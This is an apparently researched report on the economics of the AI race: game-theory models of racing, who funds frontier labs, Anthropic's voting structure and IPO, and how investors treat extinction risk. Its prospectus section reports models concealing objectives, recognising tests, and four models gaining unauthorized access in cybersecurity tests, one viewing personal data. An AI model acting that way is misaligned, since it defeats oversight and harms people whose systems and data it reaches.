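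A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AGI is safer. Suppose S is 0 and a player believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. When D is 100, the player's threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When D is 200, the threshold is zero, and the player would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to stop its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. Both players can have it at once, though at least one must be wrong about whose AGI is safer.

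### How certain is the rival?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Let k now be the chance that it does so if this player holds back, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. The threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − k)(1 − π)D] / [π(1 − S − kS)].

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
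| 100% | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 90% | 18.5 | 46.3 |
| 50% | 29.4 | 161.8 |
| 0% | 41.7 | 291.7 |

If there is even a 10 percent chance that the rival will stop, the size of the catastrophe matters again. When D is 1,000, that chance triples the threshold. Tan accepts the same logic for nuclear weapons, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The paper treats AGI differently because it assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will accelerate by default.

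Adding more players makes that assumption more plausible. Tan points out that D still cancels with many players, and if five rivals each have an even chance of going ahead, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one does. More players also raise the liability needed, since a planner would have to count D once for each of them. If the players are companies, D covers only their owners' losses, so the model leaves out nearly everyone the catastrophe would kill.

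*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, models a race between two countries without assuming that the rival will go ahead. Both countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by cutting back on safety. The first to build it gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than one half.

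If the other country is restrained, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Tan summarizes this as a cost greater than the first-mover advantage, but the actual condition is easier to meet, because the left-hand side is always less than half the gap between first and second prize. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating is 24, so restraint is stable if c is more than 24. When c is 40, a country's expected payoffs are:

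| This country's choice | Other country is restrained | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 60 | −4 |
| Acceleration | 44 | 20 |

Each country does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, which leaves both countries 40 worse off. In the right-hand column, where the other country accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 whatever the value of c, because both countries bear c either way. This is the cancellation in Tan's model. Accelerating is therefore the best response in both models to a rival that is certain to race, but the models differ on whether a rival must race.

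Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Suppose c is only 10, so that restraint would fail if they chose just once. In every round before AGI arrives, each country earns 3 if both are restrained and 2 if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns 5. Each threatens to accelerate forever if the other does so once. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the threat is enough to keep both restrained. If the chance is 50 percent, the threat fails, because the game will probably end before the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. Tan expects something similar when rivals can monitor each other. They can be patient while AGI is far away, but may sprint when one of them gets close.

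Abraham and colleagues stress that restraint can last only if each country can check what the other is doing. They also assume that both see the same risks and rewards, which real governments may not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) drops the assumption of equal players and models a frontrunner and a laggard. It argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a developer that uses a rival as an excuse for racing is partly responsible for that rivalry.

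### Companies that care only about profit

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two players that are closer to a venture fund. Both are profit-maximizing firms, and a disaster matters to them only because it would end their future profits. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it.

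In this model, whether firms race depends heavily on the size of the shared risk. Suppose both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster if they race than if they keep pace with safety research, and a firm racing alone would gain 20 points. If racing brings a constant annual risk of disaster below 10 percent, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 10 and 20 percent, racing and restraint are both stable. Above 20 percent, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't.

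The result differs from Tan's because a leader that pauses makes the world safer until its rival catches up, and the rival can see the pause and respond. In Tan's model, the players make a single irreversible choice.

This is only modestly reassuring, because the firms would still race at a risk of 9 percent a year, which amounts to a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Like a venture fund, they weigh the risk against their own profits and don't count the loss of other people's lives.

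Secrecy makes restraint harder at intermediate levels of risk. Suppose rivals see a firm's models six months after it develops them, and safety research advances at half the firm's top speed. A firm that cheats can then gain three months of top-speed work before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators who work inside the labs.

Reportedly, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing frontier AI development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Such statements are easy to make and don't show that any of these companies would stop if another did, but they are a reason not to treat a rival's acceleration as certain.

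### When can a lab replace an investor?

None of these models includes investors, so applying them to a venture fund is an inference. In one way the replacement argument should be stronger for funds than for developers, because one investor's dollar buys as much computing power as another's, while a lab can't easily replace a rare team of researchers.

It is weaker in another way. Tan's players race because they fear that if they come second, the winner might dominate them completely. A fund can turn down a lab and invest in another company instead, so nothing compels it to back the lab, even if another investor certainly will.

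How much of the money other investors replace depends on supply and demand. The price of capital is the share of the company that a lab gives up for each dollar. When one fund withdraws, the lab may have to offer better terms, which attract other investors but may also persuade it to raise less. Suppose that when terms improve for investors by 1 percent, other investors offer ε percent more money and the lab seeks η percent less. For each dollar refused, the lab's total funding then falls by

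η/(ε + η).

If ε is 9 and η is 1, a refusal to invest $1 billion reduces the lab's funding by $100 million. If the lab is determined to raise the full amount on any terms, η is zero and it loses no funding, but its existing owners give up more of the company.

An investor's refusal can make money more expensive for a lab without delaying the lab's work. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a month and wants to raise $10 billion, but one investor refuses to provide $1 billion of it. If another investor provides that money on terms slightly worse for the lab, its research plans needn't change. If nobody does, the lab has enough money for nine months instead of ten and must spend more slowly or go back to investors sooner.

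An investor who refuses should be easiest to replace when a famous lab has more offers than it can accept. A fund that would have bought existing shares from another investor is also easy to replace, since none of its money would have reached the lab. An investor should be harder to replace when few others could supply such a large sum, or when others are waiting to see what a respected fund decides. An unknown start-up has fewer alternatives, but it may need only one investor to say yes. David Cowan refused to visit Google's founders, for example, but others funded them.

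If several large investors agreed to refuse together, a lab would find it harder to replace their money. But each refusal would improve the terms for any investor who broke the agreement. A binding rule would avoid that problem, at least for the investors it covered.

Even if a refusal delays a lab, it may not make the world much safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most capable developer, so slowing the runner-up doesn't directly reduce it. Slowing the leader helps until the runner-up catches up. If catching up takes three months, a refusal that delays the leader by a year might delay the danger by only three months, unless the runner-up also slows down.

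A lab with less money might also cut safety work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough for both. The result is about resources for all firms, so it doesn't show what happens when one lab loses one investor, but it is a reason not to assume that less money means less danger.

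### Backing a more careful lab

An investor could back a lab that is more careful than its rivals instead of refusing to fund any. Suppose a single lab is certain to build AGI, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A fund then backs a competitor that is half as dangerous and equally likely to finish first. If neither lab changes how it works, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent. But if competition makes both labs hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the overall risk is 11.25 percent. The new lab makes the world more dangerous if competition raises both labs' risks by more than a third, even though it is still the safer of the two.

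Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding firms pushes all of them to move faster. Once there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so they may as well try to win. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A publicly supported project that put safety first could have a similar effect. An investor might therefore do more good by helping an existing lab make such a commitment than by adding another lab to the race.

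A careful lab may also find it hard to stay careful. Bengio and colleagues warn that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, and that a lab can lose customers by delaying a model for more tests. Competition hasn't driven out safety work, since twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but there is little evidence about how well such voluntary measures hold up over time. The lab also has a reason to match its rivals' pace, because it needs to stay near the front to influence them.

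Investors also can't rely on a lab's own opinion of its safety. Tan says that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have each justified their company's part in the race by arguing that someone responsible needs to be in it, but they can't all run the safest lab. An investor has a motive to believe whichever one it can buy shares in, because it can then see a profitable investment as a public service.

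The case for funding a careful lab also conflicts with the replacement defence. If other investors would have supplied the money anyway, the fund has added neither danger nor safety. A manager can't claim that funding a reckless lab changes nothing while funding a careful one changes a lot, unless careful labs find it harder to raise money. That may be true of a lab that promises to delay its products, but it is much less likely to be true of one that investors are competing to fund. In that case, a safety-minded investor can make a difference only by obtaining conditions that another investor wouldn't have asked for.

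## Who funds the frontier labs, and does venture logic explain it?

Some of the frontier labs' first funders weren't seeking a venture return. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers promised it $1 billion in donations, but it received only about $130 million. Donors get no financial return whether the project succeeds or fails, so venture capital's power-law logic can't explain those gifts.

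Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. The company has sold shares from the beginning, but several of its first investors were known for worrying about AI. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million to fund research on making large AI systems steerable and reliable. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had spent years funding research on extinction risk, led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and a large donor to AI safety work, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested.

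Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round in 2022, which raised $580 million according to the EA Forum. Anthropic listed two of his colleagues among the other investors. After FTX collapsed, the bankruptcy estate sold FTX's stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion, a fraction of what the shares would have been worth two years later.

The two rounds came to $704 million. Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so these early backers supplied about half a percent of it. They probably mattered more than their share suggests, because few investors were competing to fund AI labs in 2021 and anyone who refused would have been harder to replace than a later investor. But a lab that wants to stay near the front needs far more money than a few worried individuals can supply.

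### The main rounds

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The venture firm Khosla Ventures put in $50 million and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023.

The valuations below include the new money, which investors call a post-money valuation.

| Date | Lab | Amount | Valuation | Leaders or main backers |
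|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1bn | not published | Microsoft |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124m | not published | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | $580m | not published | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2024 | xAI | $6bn | $24bn | Valor, Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn | Thrive Capital |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn | SoftBank |
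| April 2025 | Safe Superintelligence | $2bn | $32bn | Greenoaks |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20bn | about $230bn | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign fund |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn | GIC, Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $119.5bn | about $1.5tn | Public shareholders and seven chip and cloud companies |

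Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a pure venture bet. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started it with two others in June 2024, and it had about ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion three months later. It said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Its investors therefore can't use early sales, as they can with most start-ups, to judge whether to keep funding it.

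xAI ended up inside another of Musk's companies. SpaceX bought it for $250 billion in early 2026 and then listed its own shares in June. PitchBook and NVCA counted the purchase as the largest exit ever by an American venture-backed company. But GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, a summary of their report, calls it a consolidation of affiliated assets more than a traditional acquisition. Musk was on both sides, so the price tells us little about what an independent buyer would have paid.

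### Suppliers and states

Three companies account for 90 percent of OpenAI's $122 billion March round, though The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) describes a long list of institutional investors. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia makes the chips that most labs use, so both can expect OpenAI to spend money with them.

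A supplier can profit from an investment that would look poor to a venture fund. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends $8 billion of that on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker makes $4 billion on the sale, so its shares could lose 40 percent of their value before it lost money overall. But if the lab would have raised the money elsewhere and bought the same chips anyway, the chipmaker would have made that profit without investing, so it should judge the investment by the return on the shares alone.

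Some contracts explicitly tie a supplier's investment in a lab to its sales to that lab. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, cites the final prospectus as its source for a deal in which the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. The money becomes available as AMD delivers its chips and Anthropic puts them to use. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers it financing to help pay for that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its shares.

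Google's position is even odder because it runs its own frontier lab. Nolan (2026) reports that in April Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and the rest if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. If Anthropic takes customers from Google's models, Google recovers some of the loss as a shareholder and a seller of computing power.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, looks more like a venture capitalist, but it has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reports that SoftBank has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and taken out a $40 billion bridge loan, due in March 2027. SoftBank's shares fell by more than 12 percent in a day in June on news that OpenAI's listing might be delayed. Limited liability protects SoftBank from OpenAI's debts, but SoftBank must repay its own loan even if its OpenAI shares become worthless.

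Governments invest too. GIC and Temasek, which manage money for Singapore, joined Anthropic's May round, as did MGX, a state-backed firm from Abu Dhabi that has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Besides a good return, a government may want data centers at home or influence over an important technology. In a July 2025 message to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei said the company would seek money from Gulf states despite his misgivings, because it would struggle to stay at the frontier without it.

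### How much of it is venture money?

Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, estimates that AI companies received about 80 percent of the world's venture money in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA counted $267.2 billion of American deals in that quarter, more than in any full year except 2021 and 2025. According to GamesBeat, the five largest deals made up 73.2 percent of that total, or about $196 billion, which left about $72 billion for every other start-up in the country.

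Late-stage funding was more concentrated. Garfinkle (2026), in *As mega-funds grab 72% of all capital raised*, reports that late-stage companies had raised $274.2 billion by the end of May, 86.4 percent of it in four rounds by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The four rounds in the table from January to May total $237 billion, which matches that share.

These figures make venture funds look more committed to the labs than they are, because the databases count a deal as venture investment whoever pays. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised OpenAI $110 billion, or 41 percent of American venture investment in the first quarter. Of that $110 billion, $35 billion depended on conditions OpenAI had yet to meet. American venture funds raised $66.7 billion from their limited partners in all of 2025, just over half the size of OpenAI's March round.

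Limited partners' money has also become concentrated in a few large funds. Six managers, including Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised 76 percent of the $47.8 billion that limited partners committed to venture funds in the first quarter. By June, funds of more than $1 billion had raised almost 72 percent of the year's total, and first-time managers less than 10 percent. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook told Garfinkle that the largest firms win deals by "pricing out the rest of the market". Small funds can't write checks as large as frontier labs want, so a limited partner that wants a stake in a lab usually has to invest through a large fund.

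The largest funds still make many small bets. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator each made 46 investments in the first quarter. But AI start-ups now receive about 75 percent of the money that technology start-ups raise at the earliest stages, and many of them build their products on the big labs' models. If the labs raised their prices or investors lost faith in AI, a fund with stakes in fifty of these start-ups could see all of them suffer. PitchBook and NVCA warn that a serious correction in AI would spread across the whole venture market.

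### Owning the rivals

In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked its new investors not to back certain competitors, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Any such understanding no longer holds. CFOtech UK's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) lists many of the investors in OpenAI's March round, and Anthropic (2026) published a list for its own round in May. At least ten investors appear on both lists, including Altimeter, Coatue, Dragoneer, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. Sequoia, which helped lead Anthropic's round, had already backed OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Some of these firms manage many separate funds, so a firm's stakes in the two labs may belong to different funds.

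Investing in several labs protects a fund against backing the wrong one. Suppose three labs are equally likely to win the market, the winner returns 12x, and the other two return nothing. A fund that puts $30 million into one lab has a one-in-three chance of 12x and otherwise loses everything. A fund that puts $10 million into each is certain to get 4x, which is also the first fund's expected return.

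If we add a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster that ruins all three labs, the expected return falls to 3.6x for both funds. The second fund's return still doesn't depend on which lab wins, but the fund has a 10 percent chance of losing everything, and investing in a fourth lab wouldn't reduce that risk.

A fund that owns stakes in rival labs should want different behavior from them than a fund that backs only one. Suppose one lab can raise its chance of winning from a third to a half by cutting back on safety, but this also raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 12 percent.

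| Fund's holding | Expected return before | Expected return after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lab that cuts back | 3.6x | 5.28x |
| All three labs equally | 3.6x | 3.52x |

The fund with only one lab gains a great deal from the shortcut, while the fund with all three loses slightly. One lab's better odds lower the others' odds, so the shortcut leaves the second fund with only the extra danger. Investors with shares in rival labs therefore have a financial reason to oppose a reckless race between those labs.

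This reason is weak, however. In this example the fund loses $2.4 million on a $30 million investment, and it would lose no more if the disaster were human extinction. Competition law also makes it risky for shared owners to persuade rivals to compete less. The fund would equally favor all three labs cutting back together if that made the whole market more valuable.

### The bets that fit the pattern

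The case for a venture explanation is strongest around 2023. *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026) reports that Menlo first backed Anthropic that year, when the company had no product or revenue, and has invested roughly $1 billion since. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) values Menlo's stake at about $25 billion at the November offer price. That is around 25 times what Menlo invested, averaged over cheap early shares and more expensive later ones. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms are in line for returns of 10x or more.

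This outcome was very uncertain. Inflection AI, another promising lab, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and nine months later Microsoft hired away its founders and most of its staff. Bessemer, whose Anthropic shares were worth about $10 billion at the offer price, warned in an April 2024 memo that its investors could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets.

Frontier labs also suit venture capital's practice of investing in stages. A lab costs far more than the biofuel plants that venture funds gave up on, but it builds a series of models and can sell each one while it prepares the next, which is usually more expensive. Investors who gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in 2024 could see how its products sold before anyone gave it $40 billion.

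PitchBook and NVCA also list investors' fear of missing out among the main reasons for the rush into AI. A manager who missed Anthropic has to explain to limited partners why a competitor's fund did so much better. A manager with that worry may invest because other managers have, whatever the expected return, so many funds end up with the same holdings.

One successful investment can cover a fund's losses on all the others. Menlo announced $3 billion of new funds in June 2026, the most in its 50 years, when its Anthropic stake was worth about $14 billion on paper. Matt Murphy of Menlo later said the firm had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five of its investors. Most funds have had no comparable success, and limited partners in typical American funds started in the past decade have so far received less cash than they put in.

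### The bets that don't

The rounds of 2026 were much larger, and they weren't long shots. Quartz (2026) notes that Anthropic's valuation rose almost two and a half times between February and May, to $965 billion. By then its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $47 billion. Investors could still lose money at that price, but they already knew that people would buy the product.

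A late investor also couldn't reasonably expect the multiples that make up for a portfolio of failures. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the November offer price would need the company to be worth about $15 trillion to make 10x, even if it never issued another share. That is roughly half of the American economy's annual output. OpenAI's investors of October 2024 had made about 4x on paper by March 2026, after allowing for the new shares sold in between. That is a superb return for eighteen months, but a fund that lost money on most of its companies couldn't rely on such returns to cover its losses.

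The original venture argument also assumed that a fund spreads its money. But a fund can start out diversified and become concentrated when one investment succeeds. Suppose it puts $10 million into each of thirty companies. If one grows to 100 times its cost and the others hold their value on average, the winner accounts for $1 billion of the fund's $1.29 billion, or 78 percent, and the fund's value then depends mainly on that company.

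This ought to make the managers more cautious, because carried interest no longer rewards gambling once a fund is far above breaking even. Menlo's partners now have a lot to lose if Anthropic has a serious accident. But they would still be cautious only about losses on their shares, and they could avoid that risk by selling.

The venture pattern explains who took the chance on unproven labs, but it explains only a small part of the money the labs now spend. A venture fund might have delayed Anthropic by refusing to invest in 2023. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's estimate, and no single venture firm's refusal would have delayed its work.

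### Who has the votes?

The venture funds own surprisingly little of Anthropic. Seyfferth (2026), in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*, cites a Reuters report that Menlo owns about 1.5 percent and Lightspeed just over 2 percent. These percentages don't quite match equal stakes of $25 billion, but both are small. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, and their shares carry no votes on general matters.

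Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the shares but hold most of the general vote through a single special share. New share issues can't dilute its voting power, and the founders would keep control even if they gave away 98 percent of their stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each has pledged to give away 80 percent. According to the prospectus, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

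However, if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their special share follows the split among the ordinary shares, which would let outside investors decide. The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Mowshowitz thinks the trust that elects four of the seven directors would then run the company, although for now the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

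Investors put up with this partly because they are used to it. According to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41 percent of companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, though that may only be because the most promising companies can insist on such terms.

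Investors can influence a lab without having votes. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, and none of the company's investors had the right to stop it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid, without pointing to a particular danger, so this wasn't a clear case of investors overruling a safety decision. But it showed that a board with full legal control may be unable to use it against the company's largest backer and employees.

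Investors can also attach conditions to their money, and the published conditions set by the labs' largest investors mostly reward growth. Amazon's last $35 billion for OpenAI depends on the company going public or reaching a technological milestone, and AMD's money for Anthropic depends on chips. If a lab gets more money for reaching a technical goal, it has a reason to get there sooner. The contracts may contain unpublished safety terms, and Zinner rightly points out that a supplier with contractual power over Anthropic hasn't necessarily used it. Still, in the published terms, the investors with the most bargaining power asked for things that help their own businesses.

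### When everyone owns a share

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering raised $93.5 billion. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders and the rest to Anthropic. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. The base offering of $81.3 billion broke the record set in June, when SpaceX raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

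The shares rose 17 percent on the first day and lost half that gain on the second. According to Fortune, they fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45 percent above it by December 4. A high share price would let Anthropic raise more money cheaply later.

A listing lets venture funds pass their remaining risk to others. Menlo's Murphy told CNBC that the firm's job is to get money "back into foundations and endowments", which it can do by selling shares or distributing them to its limited partners. The title of The Information's report suggests that the funds are in no hurry to sell, so for now they share the risk with the public.

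The buyers of the labs' shares will increasingly be people who never chose to invest in AI, because an index fund buys every company in its index in proportion to each company's size. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because it has to balance their interests against a public purpose. An index fund can't make that judgement or decide that a lab is too dangerous to own. It pays the market price, and its savers may not know that they own the shares.

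Even universal owners, the investors expected to object to dangerous shortcuts, can gain from them on average if the lab is valuable enough. In the earlier example, a pension fund that owned 0.1 percent of everything lost $51 million on average when a $100 billion lab skipped some safety tests. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth fifteen times as much as that lab. If the same shortcut, with its 1 percent chance of a ruinous accident, added a fifth to the value of a $1.5 trillion lab, the lab's expected gain would be $282 billion, while the expected loss elsewhere would still be $70 billion. The pension fund would gain $212 million on average and should want the lab to take the risk.

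That calculation leaves out where the lab's gain comes from. If more than about 70 percent of it came from customers and profits taken from other companies in the index, the pension fund would again lose overall. But if most of the gain is new wealth, universal owners will have less and less financial reason to restrain the labs as the labs become a larger part of the market.

Households have more to lose from AI than their investments. Suppose someone has $50,000 in an index fund, with 2 percent of it in Anthropic. If those shares rose tenfold, they would gain $9,000. At Jones's figure of about $100,000 per percentage point of extinction risk, that gain would make up for only about 0.09 points. Someone with no shares would bear the same risk and gain only from whatever good the technology did.

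## How have investors treated the risk of extinction?

In its prospectus of October 2026, Anthropic warned its first public shareholders that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appeared in an unusually long risk section. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Mills reports that the section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Most of it covers ordinary dangers, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power.

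### The prospectus

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main passages. Anthropic thought the danger would be greatest if people misused AI systems, turned them into weapons or let them operate with little supervision. It also said that, even without a malicious user, a system could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" if its aims did not match what people intended, its developers had specified its objective badly, or it acted to preserve itself.

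Anthropic warned that the risk may become harder for investors to judge. According to Nolan, the company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what its developers want, "may decline as a result". A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, in which Anthropic said that models' awareness of its tests was a significant limitation.

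Anthropic's reliance on its own models also makes it harder for shareholders to judge whether those models are safe. The models write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could interfere with the work meant to catch it. They may also soon do more work than human reviewers can check. If Anthropic finds fewer problems next year, shareholders will struggle to tell whether its models have become safer or better at hiding problems.

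The actual harm Anthropic disclosed was much smaller. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond the tasks it gave them. These incidents show that a lab can lose control of a test, but they fall far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

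After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The central sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", which leaves unclear whether the company shares those concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, evidently does, since Nolan notes that he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic treated alignment as a fairly routine problem and understated what it would sacrifice for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company.

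That criticism of the wording seems fair, but Anthropic did mention the risk. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that companies selling shares to the public have to set out the risks "very clearly". The law protects only the buyers, though. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that nobody asked everyone else whether they accept the risk.

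The business plan may matter more than the wording. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic mainly plans to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and didn't say in the draft how much it spent. Earlier in September, Anthropic had said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week.

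### What people in finance said

Some Anthropic staff had been much blunter. In early September 2026 one researcher resigned, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

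The financial press joked about the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered Anthropic's lawyers mock risk factors. One said the company's noble mission justified the collapse of civilization, and also mentioned China.

Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people in finance whether warnings about AI and extinction bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, answered "No." He explained that the question of whether a company might end civilization doesn't necessarily come up in his meetings.

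Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on revenue. If anything, the danger counted in the labs' favor, because if AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves. This reasoning makes some sense for cyberattacks, where a bank may well need a good model to protect itself from criminals using another one, but less for extinction, because the defense might fail and leave no customers.

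Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Paul Kedrosky, another investor, said opinions were "all over the map". Some investors worried that the talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute theirs.

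Those are four people in one news article, and two of them are analysts rather than investors. No published survey appears to have asked investors how likely they think extinction is. The closest is Bank of America's monthly poll of fund managers, which asks them to name the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely event that would severely damage markets. About a week after the staff warnings, Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) reported that a third of the managers had chosen a disorderly rise in bond yields. By November the most common answer was an AI bubble, chosen by 34 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026).

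The managers acted on that worry. HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that in October, a month after the extinction warnings, managers with an unusually large share of technology stocks outnumbered those with an unusually small share by 37 percentage points. The gap fell to 12 points in November, when managers had begun to doubt that the biggest technology companies could keep up their spending on AI. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), Duncan Weldon describes a longer series of such worries. Investors first feared that AI wouldn't work, then that it would work so well that it would ruin software companies, and then that AI shares were overpriced and too large a part of the market.

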